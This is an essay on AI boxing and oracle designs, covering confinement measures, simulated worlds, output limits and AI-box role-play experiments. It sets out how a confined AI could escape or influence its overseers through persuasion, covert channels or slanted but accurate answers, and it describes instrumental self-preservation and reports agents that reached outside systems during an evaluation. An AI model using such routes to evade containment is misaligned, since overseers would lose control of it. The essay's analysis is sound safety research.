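# AI boxing and oracle designs, their shared weaknesses, and how they compare with utility indifference

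## Why people have proposed confining a capable AI

AI boxing means running an AI in an isolated environment that limits its physical reach and the information that flows in and out. An oracle is an AI designed to affect the world only by answering questions. AI safety researchers proposed both for cases where people have a system far more capable than themselves and cannot be sure that its goals are harmless. Boxing and the simplest oracle designs leave those goals unchanged. Other proposals change the goals directly, including utility indifference, which adjusts them so that the system gains nothing by making a chosen event, such as its own shutdown, more or less likely.

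The case for confining a capable AI starts from the argument that a system can be dangerous even if its goal is harmless, such as playing chess.

### How a harmless goal can lead to harm

Writers on the subject usually model a capable AI as an agent that maximises expected utility. Its utility function gives every possible outcome a number. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the largest total.

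Suppose a robot's utility is the number of chess games it wins this month. In this invented example, it will win 100 games if it runs all month, but there is a 10% chance that its owner unplugs it on the first morning, in which case it wins none. If the robot does nothing about this, its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it spends time making the plug hard to reach, it wins 2 fewer games but cuts the chance of being unplugged to 1%. Its expected utility is then 0.99 × 98, or about 97, so it guards the plug. It would give up as many as nine games for the same protection. The robot can also have a reason to acquire more computing power. If getting it means winning 5 fewer games, but better play then wins 20 more, expected utility rises from 90 to 0.9 × 115 = 103.5.

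The robot's utility function counts only games won. It has no term for survival, wealth, or harm done to anyone along the way. The calculation would be the same if the function counted theorems proved instead.

The chess robot is a favourite example of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A system would protect its goals for the same reason that the robot would resist being unplugged. In a later version of the example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), someone tries to make the robot value checkers as well, and the robot resists because it would then play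 less chess.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a reason to expect a self-improving AI to maximise expected utility. He describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller can drive in circles for ever, using up time and fuel without ending up anywhere they like better. A theorem in economics shows more generally that an agent is open to losses of this kind if it does not act as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro infers that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself will remove such flaws when the repair takes few enough resources. The argument gives less reason to expect this of a system that never revises its own design.

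In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the conclusion more carefully as the "instrumental convergence thesis", which says that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence alone does not ensure kinder aims. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug of the sort people feel. Most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, for example, but would not call it a drive. Writers on this subject who say an AI "wants" something usually mean only that it has an instrumental reason to pursue it.

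In Bostrom's version, the reason to survive applies only to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future and who could still help achieve it by continuing to exist. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to keep a particular copy running, as long as something with the same goal keeps running.

Some critics reject the argument altogether. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves that its programmers defined. More computing power will let the program search that space further, but will never lead it to consider being unplugged, because that is not a chess move. This seems right about chess programs, but it does not apply to a system whose model of the world includes its own hardware and the people around it, which is the kind of system anyone would think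 of confining.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a harder problem. *Instrumental Divergence* models an agent whose desires are drawn at random and uses decision theory to work out which choices it will tend to make. Gallow finds that such an agent is somewhat biased towards leaving less to chance and keeping its present desires, but would not give better than even odds that it promotes its own survival or gathers resources. Part of the analysis concerns single choices, which leave little room for actions that are valuable only for what they make possible later. Designers also choose goals for their usefulness, and useful goals often require time and continued operation, as winning chess games does. Still, Gallow's result is a good reason to distrust claims about "almost any goal". The case for confinement can rest on a weaker claim, that the goals people are likely to give a capable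 system, deliberately or by mistake, would often give it reasons to preserve itself and gather resources.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

If that is right, there are two ways to intervene. Capability control limits what a system can do, whatever its goals. Motivational control shapes those goals so that the system has no reason to cause harm. With the chess robot, capability control would put the plug behind a wall that the robot cannot get past, so that it could no longer choose the option worth 97. Motivational control would rewrite the utility function so that guarding the plug no longer scored higher than leaving it alone.

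Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made this division standard. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, the book lists four methods of capability control, one of which is boxing. Stunting limits the system's intellect or its information. Tripwires are tests, run without the system's knowledge, that shut it down if it crosses some line. Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings to reward cooperation. They fit this list poorly, because a reward only works on a system that wants it.

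The later essay *Option control* instead separates control of an agent's abilities from control of its environment, because what the agent can do depends on both. In those terms, boxing is control of the environment. It can leave the system as capable as before, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to use those capabilities but is also a reason for concern.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

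"Box" describes an AI system's surroundings and "oracle" describes its job, but people often conflate the two. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Oracle* notes that writers sometimes treat the study of oracles as simply the study of boxed oracles. However, a question-answering system with an open internet connection is an oracle without a box. An agent that pursues its goals inside a sealed simulation and answers no questions is boxed but is not an oracle.

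Bostrom's book discusses the oracle alongside three other kinds of system, and *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, defines them. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow example. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Suppose a city wants less traffic. An oracle, when asked, would describe a scheme of tolls and bus lanes. A genie, ordered to cut congestion by a fifth, would put a scheme into effect and stop. A sovereign with the city's welfare as its goal might decide for itself to work on traffic, and then move on to housing.

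The lines between oracles, genies and sovereigns are not firm. Bostrom thinks the one between genie and sovereign is thin, which is plausible because a sufficiently broad command leaves a genie with almost as much to decide as a sovereign has. Each kind of system could also more or less do the work of the others. For example, an oracle that can answer any question can explain how to build a genie. The differences therefore matter less for what people could eventually achieve with a system than for where they can check its work before something happens. With an oracle, someone reads the blueprint before anyone builds from it. Bostrom accordingly advises anyone planning to keep a genie under heavy physical containment to have it produce blueprints instead of acting.

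Bostrom's book defines the fourth kind, the tool, as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour" (quoted by a reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 16*). The idea owes much to Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator who in 2012 offered Google Maps as the model. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one. Nothing would lead it to trick the driver into taking that route, because it isn't maximizing any quantity that depends on what the driver does. Karnofsky said that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, whereas the tool shows the calculation to a person. He was contrasting tools with the oracles then under discussion, which he took to be hostile agents held in a box by force.

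An oracle could be a tool with no aims concerning its users, or a full agent with its own goals that it can act on only through its answers. Most of the difficulties with oracles arise with the agent kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted that anyone could build an oracle that wasn't an agent, because a system has to direct its own thinking to find good answers, and he thought that doing so requires goals.

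### From confined programs to confined AI

The idea of confinement was applied to ordinary software before it was applied to superintelligent AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data can prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program, which Lampson calls the service, needs the data to do its job.

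A single rule is enough to confine a service: it must keep no memory between uses and call no other program. Lampson called this total isolation and judged it "quite impractical", because ordinary programs constantly rely on the system that runs them. In the workable version, a confined program may call another program if that one is also confined or the customer trusts it, and the customer decides in advance what goes into every channel that an outsider could observe. These include what Lampson named covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find all of them in a system of even moderate complexity. Where closing them would take too many resources, the customer can settle for limiting how much information leaks.

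Much of this carried over to AI, including wiping memory, trusting only a few components, and limiting how much can leak through a channel that nobody can fully close. The adversary is different, though. Lampson's service has no aims of its own and leaks because its owner wrote it to. Its output to the customer isn't a threat, since the problem is to stop the program from telling anyone except its caller. With a boxed AI, the caller is the person at risk. Lampson mentioned that a service might fail to do what its owner had promised, but set the matter aside, partly because a cheated customer has the incorrect outputs as evidence. But someone who consults a system because it knows more than they do may not be able to tell which outputs are incorrect.

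People were arguing about boxed AI in these terms by the early 2000s. In 2002 Yudkowsky ran role-playing experiments in which he played the confined system and tried to persuade a gatekeeper, who had the power to release it, to do so. His *Dreams of Friendliness*, an early reply to the oracle proposal, warns that a powerful system without its makers' values is frightening even if it "only 'wants to answer questions'". According to the *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, the name "oracle" came from Bostrom.

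The proposal got a full-length treatment from three researchers at Oxford. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and they make three assumptions about how it is built:

- It runs on a spatially limited substrate, such as a particular computer. Without this, it would be unclear what was inside the box.
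- Its operators can easily shut it down and reset it to an earlier state, so that it need not carry plans over from one question to the next.
- Its background knowledge sits in a separate store that it can read but not write to, and that the operators can detach. They can then reset the system without losing what it knows, and it cannot leave notes there for its later self.

These are substantial assumptions. The first is harder to satisfy when a system is spread over many networked machines. The third suits a program that consults a database much better than it suits a neural network, which holds both its knowledge and the machinery that uses it in the same trained parameters.

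*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* says that a box alone would not make a superintelligent system safe, but it still argues for using one. Its reasons include that imperfect precautions remove some dangers. For example, a system without access to manufacturing has fewer ways to do damage than one with it. Operators can also combine the box with other controls, including controls on the system's motivation.

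The paper's most interesting reason for confining an AI concerns disagreement about values. Libertarians, communists and the followers of any given religion would each want an autonomous AI to act on their own values, but the paper claims that they would all accept the same description of a safe oracle, as one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Since that description is much shorter than a full account of anyone's values, a safe oracle should be far easier to specify. This is plausible, but requiring accuracy leaves a lot unspecified. Many questions worth asking an oracle have several accurate answers, and which one it gives may greatly affect what people then do.

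The question behind these proposals is whether a system that would be unsafe if free could be safe when confined and still be useful. Lampson's total isolation makes the system safe but useless, because an AI that sends nothing out helps nobody. Usefulness also matters for safety, since a confined system that accomplishes little may only delay the danger until somebody less careful builds an unconfined one.

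## What a box restricts

A box combines several restrictions, and developers can impose some without the others. They might cut a system off from every network but let it write answers of any length, or let it act in a simulated world but tell it nothing about the real one. The restrictions differ greatly in how much they reduce the system's usefulness, and those that reduce it most do not always give the most protection.

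### Physical barriers

The most familiar restriction is an air gap, meaning that the system's computer has no connection to the internet or any other outside machine. The system then has no ordinary way to copy itself elsewhere or operate distant equipment. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes what else people would need to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as able as a person at most cognitive tasks. This includes logs they can trust to show what the system is really computing, and hardware they can trust to return to a clean state when the test ends. An air gap doesn't ensure either of these, and it makes development harder, so developers may add their own connections to get around technical problems.

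A box also withholds manipulators such as robot arms, and ideally control over anything with moving parts. This stops the system from building or breaking things directly, but people can still do so on its advice. The main drawback is delay, since an oracle that designs an experiment has to wait for somebody to run it, though the delay may itself add some safety. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, point out that a system able to experiment could work out how its surroundings function without being told.

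Simple barriers are safer than clever ones. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends "dumb" precautions because a very intelligent system might conceivably defeat an advanced electronic lock, but without limbs it could not kick down a wall. A lock has to admit some people and keep others out. Its designers can make mistakes in how it does this, and a more intelligent adversary is more likely to find them. A wall lets no one through, so getting past it takes force, which intelligence alone does not supply.

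Something similar holds for software. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes proving mathematically that the ordinary code between an AI and the world lets through only certain types of action. Suppose an AI controls a building's heating and the code accepts only five temperature settings. However capable the AI is, it has no way to request a sixth. This guarantee does not weaken as the AI improves, but its value depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. If one of them is "run any program", the proof rules out very little. The proof also applies to a formal description of the code, and the running code may not match that description. Nor does the proof show that the AI will choose well among the permitted actions, so the AI controlling the heating could still pick the coldest setting in January.

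### Limited knowledge

A system that knows nothing about people, computer security or its own hardware has little information it could use to plan an escape. Babcock and colleagues therefore count personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and negotiation, and manuals for the system's own equipment as sensitive information. Security engineers usually distrust defences that depend on secrecy, because attackers can discover the secret. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues argue that secrecy is more workable here because the researchers control everything the system learns from.

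Limiting an oracle's input is a weak restriction because the oracle can infer more than it is told. For example, it would learn something from a request for a better bridge alloy about the strength of gravity where the inhabitants live, the state of their industry, and what they want to cross. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that operators cannot measure how much they are giving away. It bases this on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a given piece of data. Finding a short program means finding structure in the data. No general method can compute the shortest length, but a superintelligent system would come closer to it than people could, so it would find structure that they had missed. The paper therefore rates limiting a system's input as less useful than resetting the system or placing it in a simulated world.

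How far such inference could go is an open question. The 2017 guidelines describe two opposing views. Yudkowsky speculates that a superintelligent mind could learn much of how the world works from very little data, while Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, thinks knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation. If George is right, withholding information is a better defence than the Kolmogorov argument suggests.

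Either way, this defence makes an oracle much less useful. An oracle that knows nothing about people cannot advise on epidemics or taxes. It also cannot easily learn what people value, because, as the guidelines note, information about human preferences is also useful for manipulating humans. A large language model learns from a vast quantity of human writing, so it already has most of the information this restriction would withhold. Its developers can still keep particular facts from it, such as how they monitor it.

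### Limited output

Limits on output let operators calculate exactly how much information gets through. If an oracle may answer only "yes" or "no", each answer doubles the number of possible messages, so twenty answers allow 2^20, or about one million. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests allowing a third option, "undetermined". Each answer then triples the number of possible messages, and twenty answers allow 3^20, or about 3.5 billion.

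Even 3.5 billion possibilities leave little room for a hidden message. With one million, the oracle could spell out any string of four letters but not every string of five. With 3.5 billion, it could spell out any string of six. Spelling out a hundred-letter sentence letter by letter would take about 470 yes-or-no answers, though an efficient code would need fewer. This limit makes it much harder for the oracle to talk an operator into something.

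More informative answers use up the allowance faster. A probability to three decimal places has about a thousand possible values, so a single estimate can carry about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. That may still be worthwhile if the operators then need fewer follow-up questions.

Limiting the number of bits an AI can send doesn't limit the effect of its message, which depends on what the reader was already prepared to do. Suppose a city asks an AI whether the design of a dam is sound and gets a false "yes". The answer carries one bit, the information in a single choice between two equally likely options. But the city already has the plans, the site and the intention to build, so the answer could lead to a flooded valley. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) makes the general point that an AI in a perfect box can still affect the world through its answers.

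An oracle with a stake in the outcome may not need to lie, since many questions have more than one accurate answer. If twenty decisions each depend on such a question, the oracle chooses among a million combinations of decisions. Someone who checked the answers one at a time might find nothing wrong.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, aimed to define the AI confinement problem precisely and to design a protocol for consulting a confined AI. The protocol restricts the questions as well as the answers. Operators may ask only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without the AI. For example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally promising, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The AI says which to try first. If it picks the wrong one, the cure arrives three years late, as it might have if the scientist had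 tossed a coin.

This limits the damage one bad answer can do, provided the experts who review the questions are right that both options are harmless. But it excludes most of the questions anyone would want a superintelligent oracle to answer, since people cannot answer those themselves. Over a long series of safe questions, the AI would also still choose the order in which people pursue a research programme. The low-bandwidth oracle develops restricted answers into a formal design. Babcock and colleagues accept that allowing only a few multiple-choice answers would keep a system from persuading people to release it, but say the restriction would make the system much less useful and much harder to develop and study.

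Encryption can control who reads an AI's outputs, and when. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. If developers run an AI this way, its outputs are encrypted too, so without the secret key people can't read them and machines can't carry them out as commands. The keyholder can leave outputs encrypted until the right people and safeguards are in place, but a decrypted answer can mislead its reader as much as any other answer. Encrypted computation is also far slower than ordinary computation.

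### Resets and time limits

Resetting the system after every answer interrupts long plans and also prevents it from gradually learning about its operators. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates resetting as more useful than a simulated world. A reset works only if it clears every place where the system could have left a record. Babcock and colleagues therefore say that a container should never give the system enough access to rewrite its hardware's firmware.

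The operators' memories do not reset. If an operator copies yesterday's answer into today's question to follow up on it, the system gets part of its memory back, in words it chose. Forbidding this makes long projects awkward, because the operators have to explain the problem afresh each time and the system cannot learn from its mistakes. A reset also does not prevent a plan that needs only one answer.

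A time limit caps how long the system may work before it has to answer or stop, which leaves less room for elaborate planning. But a fast system can do a lot of reasoning in a short time. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers a machine that reasons a thousand times faster than a person. In one hour, that machine could do 1,000 hours of human reasoning, or about six months of full-time work. Operators could cap the number of computing steps instead, but a tight cap would also prevent the system from solving hard problems, which are the ones people most want help with. A time limit also doesn't restrict the system's goals to the short term. A system that stops after a minute may still have a utility function that counts what happens next year, which gives it a reason to choose its answer based on its effects that far ahead.

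### Simulated worlds

A more ambitious proposal is to build the AI inside a virtual environment. The AI can act freely there while its developers watch how it behaves and decide whether to give it access to anything real. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed this proposal in a 2010 article on the "singularity", a rapid growth in machine intelligence in which each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one. In the ideal case, which he called a leakproof singularity, nothing would escape from the simulation. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Chalmers's conclusion that this is "impossible, or at least pointless".

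A simulation that lets nothing out is useless, like a program in Lampson's total isolation. People must at least observe it, which already leaks information, and those people can also release the AI. Chalmers argued that if a system far more intelligent than humans can talk to its observers, it could work out what to say to get them to release it. If it can't talk to them but has access to human texts, it could learn enough psychology from the texts to behave in a way that leads observers to let it out.

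The developers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well. They could refuse to communicate with the AI or tell it anything about people, but they could not remove every clue, because the design of its world reflects their choices. Even without clues, the AI could consider the possibility that its world had designers and act in ways that might persuade them to release it.

The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, but it does not establish how large the leak has to be. Suppose researchers run a simulated economy overnight and record only whether it collapsed. An AI inside the simulation would find it very hard to persuade anyone of anything with that one bit. Chalmers makes a similar allowance in *The Singularity*, a later reply to commentators. He imagines superintelligent beings who leave millions of simulations running unwatched and collect statistics at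 the end. He suggests that these simulations might pose little danger to them, since the greatest danger comes from simulations that somebody observes. The conclusion that the AI will escape depends much more on how persuasive it could be to people who watch it closely.

Chalmers still favoured simulated worlds for the first systems at or somewhat above human level. He thought it reasonable to expect a period in which people could study such systems without giving them control of anything, and he considered a simulation almost certainly safer than a robot body. Simulating a world in full physical detail would take enormous computing power, so he suggested giving the simulated world simple physics and running the AI's mind as a separate process outside it. The AI would then find no trace of its own workings in its world, which would make it harder for the AI to alter itself. Chalmers also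 worried that switching off a simulation with conscious inhabitants would amount to killing them, and suggested slowing it down instead.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom replied in their 2012 paper on oracles that a simulated world could still work for an oracle that answers only technical questions. An oracle that proves theorems or lays out circuits doesn't need to know about people, so its world can contain mathematics or electronics and little else. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes adding "fake levels of reality" by running one virtual machine inside another, so that a system that escaped the innermost one would still be inside a simulation.

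This is a good answer for a narrow range of uses. Researchers already do something like it when they train a program that encounters only a video game. A guarantee would be much harder to get. Babcock and colleagues say it would require proving that even a full description of the virtual world, including the AI's own computations, contains too little information to reveal anything significant about the outside world. They doubt such a proof is feasible.

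A simulated world is less reliable as a test of how an AI would behave outside it. An AI may behave well only while it suspects it is in a simulation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that researchers have observed current systems behaving differently depending on whether they infer that their situation is simulated or real. Good behaviour in the simulation is therefore weak evidence about behaviour after release, even if the simulation works perfectly as a barrier.

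### Security against usefulness

How much inconvenience is worth accepting depends on what the box is for. Yampolskiy hoped that his protocol might delay the harm from superintelligent systems while people benefited from them. In *The AI containment problem*, a later essay for general readers, he calls secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. He also held that nobody should ever release a confined AI, even one that seemed benign. Chalmers was unsure about this, because somebody will probably build an unconfined system sooner or later, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

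Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy agree that containment is not a long-term solution. They want researchers to use a box for testing while developing systems that are safe for other reasons, such as corrigibility, which means tolerating or assisting correction by their makers. The tests that would show whether a system is safe to test may themselves be dangerous, so Babcock and colleagues want a container that stays secure even if the system inside turns out to be much more intelligent than anyone expected. It should also let testers repeat a run exactly, keep simultaneous tests from influencing one another, and include tripwires that the system can neither remove nor examine in detail. In 2016 no available software met all these requirements.

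Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by the burden they impose. A light measure takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. A medium one, such as preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, noticeably slows the system or its development. Heavy measures, such as yes-or-no answers or encrypted computation, severely reduce what the system can do. Earlier researchers had concentrated on heavy measures because a superintelligent system might be able to exploit any flaw that seems possible in theory. Babcock and colleagues expect that a responsible team might accept measures that keep its costs within the same order of magnitude, but that a team in a competitive race would reject heavy ones.

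If so, the measures with the strongest theoretical case are the ones that developers are least likely to adopt. Making a box stricter can also make it less secure in practice, since a researcher who runs into one of its limits may disable an important safeguard to get round it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the secure containment of risky systems a growing challenge because people increasingly want systems that act on their own and use the internet.

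Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy propose combining several cheaper measures of different kinds. They did not think any single product was enough, because people had discovered critical flaws within the previous two years in every major software isolation tool they examined. If each of three barriers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Against an intelligent adversary, the failures probably would not be independent, because whatever enables a system to defeat one barrier may help it defeat the next. Using dissimilar barriers reduces this problem but does not remove it.

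*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes keeping many very different superintelligent systems isolated in separate boxes, and acknowledges that this raises the chance that at least one escapes. If each of twenty boxes had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The proposal does not specify how to build the boxes.

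## The argument that a capable system would get past its precautions

Any barrier can fail through bad luck or poor engineering. A stronger claim, common in writing about superintelligent AI, is that a sufficiently capable system would anticipate its makers' precautions and defeat them. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The system's goals concern the world outside the box.
2. Getting out of the box, or influencing the world from inside it, would serve those goals.
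3. At least one output that the box permits would lead to release or influence, if people responded to it in the right way.
4. The system can work out which output that is.
5. People will respond to it in that way.

If all five are true and the system acts on its goals, it gets out or gets the influence it wants. The designers of a box need to make only one premise reliably false to block the argument. A short list of permitted answers works against premise 3, because it leaves out most of the outputs that might help the system. Withholding information about people works against premise 4, and motivational control works against premises 1 and 2.

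If each of the five premises is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But the premises are probably not independent. A system that predicts people well is more likely to find an effective message, and people are more likely to act on the message it finds. The chance that all five are true would then be higher than 33%, and even 33% would be an alarming chance of losing control of a superintelligent system.

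### Escape as a single choice

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, reduce the argument to one decision. An oracle answers a question by choosing one output from the list o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e. Choosing e eventually lets it escape, while any other output ends the episode with the oracle still in its box. Escape earns the highest possible reward and everything else earns strictly less, so an oracle that maximises reward chooses e.

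The conclusion follows immediately because all five premises are built into the model. The high reward for escape covers premises 1 and 2. The oracle knows where each output leads, and e always works, which covers premises 4 and 5. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume premise 3 when they put e on the list. They call this assumption "deliberately pessimistic" and do not try to prove it. They also say it is unclear how easily an oracle could manipulate people through its answers, or what precautions people would take.

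The reason given for assuming an arbitrarily intelligent oracle is that a design that is safe with one should also be safe with a weaker one. That is a good reason to test designs under that assumption, but it is not evidence that a real system would escape.

Whether the oracle tries to escape depends heavily on what happens if the attempt fails. Suppose instead that the oracle is unsure whether e will work. Escape is worth 1, an honest answer is worth 0.9, and a failed attempt is worth 0 because the operators notice it and shut the oracle down. If e works with probability p, trying it has an expected value of p, so the oracle tries only if p is above 0.9.

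Suppose that e is also a good answer to the question. If the attempt fails, the oracle still gets 0.9, so trying is worth p + 0.9(1 − p), or 0.9 + 0.1p, which is more than 0.9 however small p is. Punishing failed attempts therefore works only if operators can recognise them. This would be hardest when the oracle doesn't lie but picks whichever accurate answer suits it best.

### Whether the system would want to get out

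The obvious objection to premise 1 is that a system may have no goals about the outside world. A program whose only goal is to find a valid proof of a given theorem would gain nothing from access to its operators' bank accounts. Some designs try to make premise 1 false, for example by sealing the system in a room until its reward is settled.

However, the chess robot had a reason to guard its plug even though its goal did not mention the plug. An oracle that values the number of questions it answers correctly over its lifetime would likewise have a reason to get people to ask easier ones. An oracle that values only its current answer would not have that reason, but its developers would have to be sure they had built one. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents reached outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning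 and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

Premise 2 can fail even if premise 1 is true. A system might care about the outside world and still do best by answering questions honestly, because an escape attempt could end in shutdown. Gallow found that an agent with random desires would have no better than even odds of gathering resources, which is a further reason for doubt.

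Premise 2 is easier to defend if "influence" includes small effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that news aggregation programs are already very weak manipulative oracles, since they influence users through the stories they deliver. Such a program doesn't need to leave its server to get more clicks. But this broader reading makes the conclusion less alarming. A system that slants its answers to get easier questions is a nuisance, but showing that it would try to take control of anything important requires further argument.

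Some writers instead conclude that if premises 1 and 2 are true of a system, nobody should have built it.

### Whether an effective message exists, and whether the system could find it

Premise 3 is more plausible the more the system is allowed to write. There are about 10^1415 possible strings of a thousand letters, and it would be surprising if none of them could change a given reader's mind about something important. If the system is allowed to say only "yes" or "no", quite possibly neither answer would get it released.

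There may be no message, however long, that would work on a well-prepared reader. A commenter under the LessWrong post *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a simple defence, which is to decide in advance to answer every offer by saying that it may well be true but the answer is still no. No argument can persuade someone who sticks to this, because their refusal doesn't depend on the argument.

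This defence covers only requests for release. An engineer who asks an oracle to design a bridge intends to build something like what it describes, or there would be no point in asking. People also break resolutions. Yudkowsky argues that a superhuman AI would make the gatekeeper want to let it out, so it would not have to overcome a wish to keep it confined. Many people reply that they can't imagine anything that would have this effect on them. That is weak evidence, since a more intelligent system could think of arguments that they can't, though this doesn't show that such an argument exists.

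The usual objection to premise 4 is that intelligence does not give a system unlimited power. A perfect chess player with only a king will still lose to a competent opponent who has a king and a queen. A good box would put the system in a similarly hopeless position. To find an effective message, the system has to predict how a particular person will react, and it may have few chances to test its predictions. If operators shut it down after one failed attempt, it has to succeed the first time.

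The reply is that chess has fixed rules that both players know, whereas a box is a collection of equipment and habits that nobody fully understands. The designers have to think of every weakness because the system needs to find only one. This is a good reason to expect a box to have weaknesses, but not to expect the system to find one before its operators do. A separate argument, from the theory of computation, is meant to show that no general method could guarantee containment, regardless of the operators.

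Precautions may also fail because they have to hold for a long time. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) imagines that people receive an AI in a message from another civilisation and run it on an isolated computer on the moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The paper argues that its keepers would eventually release it, because even a military-style project depends on people who go home and have feelings of their own, and strict regimes do not last. If the chance of release were 1% each year, the total chance over a century would be about 63%. But that calculation assumes that people keep the AI running for a century and never get better at guarding it. The argument is strongest against permanent boxing, which most advocates of boxing don't propose.

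### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky ran role-playing experiments over text chat to test whether a gatekeeper would let an AI out of its box. He wanted to challenge people who said that nothing even a superhuman AI could say would persuade them to do so. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July 2002. Both let the AI out, even though Yudkowsky had promised to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept it in.

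Those two games had only two agreed rules: they would last at least two hours, and neither player would reveal what happened apart from the outcome. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller protocol for later games. Some of its rules make it harder for the AI player to win:

- The AI player cannot offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily. Tricking them into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to get free.
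- The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including by refusing to be convinced or dropping out of character.

Other rules make the AI player's task easier. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full time and cannot consult real friends. If they ask for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. The AI player also decides the result of any test, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one and say it works. A real organisation could take the week, run the test itself and require several people to agree.

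Yudkowsky later played three more games after people offered him much larger stakes. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped. Bloom and Multicore report in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, and won many but not all of them. A player who writes as Tuxedage won a game as the AI and then played two more to find out whether the win had been luck. He accepted the highest bidders as opponents and lost both games, one of which lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words.

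These results show that a human player can use a text conversation to persuade someone who has resolved to refuse and has money at stake. A superintelligent system might do better. But the games provide very little evidence about how often such persuasion would succeed. Yudkowsky won three games out of five. Even if his opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers, the 95% confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15% to 95%.

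The gatekeepers in these experiments were not a random sample. Yudkowsky's first opponents cared enough about the question to volunteer, and some later gatekeepers paid to play. People who found the idea silly or dull would have stayed away, and they might have been the hardest to persuade. People who lost while playing the AI may also have been less likely to write about it, so the published record may overstate how often the AI side wins.

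Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that readers could not decide afterwards that they would never have fallen for the winning argument. This is a reasonable worry, but the secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether the argument would work outside a game. A gatekeeper might have given in because they enjoyed the story, or because a win for the AI would make other people take the danger more seriously. Neither reason would apply to guarding a real system. Giving in cost the first two gatekeepers no more than $20. A real gatekeeper would have far more reason to refuse, although a real AI could offer things that a person playing one cannot. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

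### What large experiments have measured

There is now much better evidence about how well AI persuades people in general. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 by text for ten minutes. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as their age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing with it more were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, it did not clearly outperform people. On topics where opinions were strongest, its advantage was not statistically significant even with the facts.

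The study originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive when it knew the facts than when it didn't. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this finding in *Author Correction* after discovering a calculation error.

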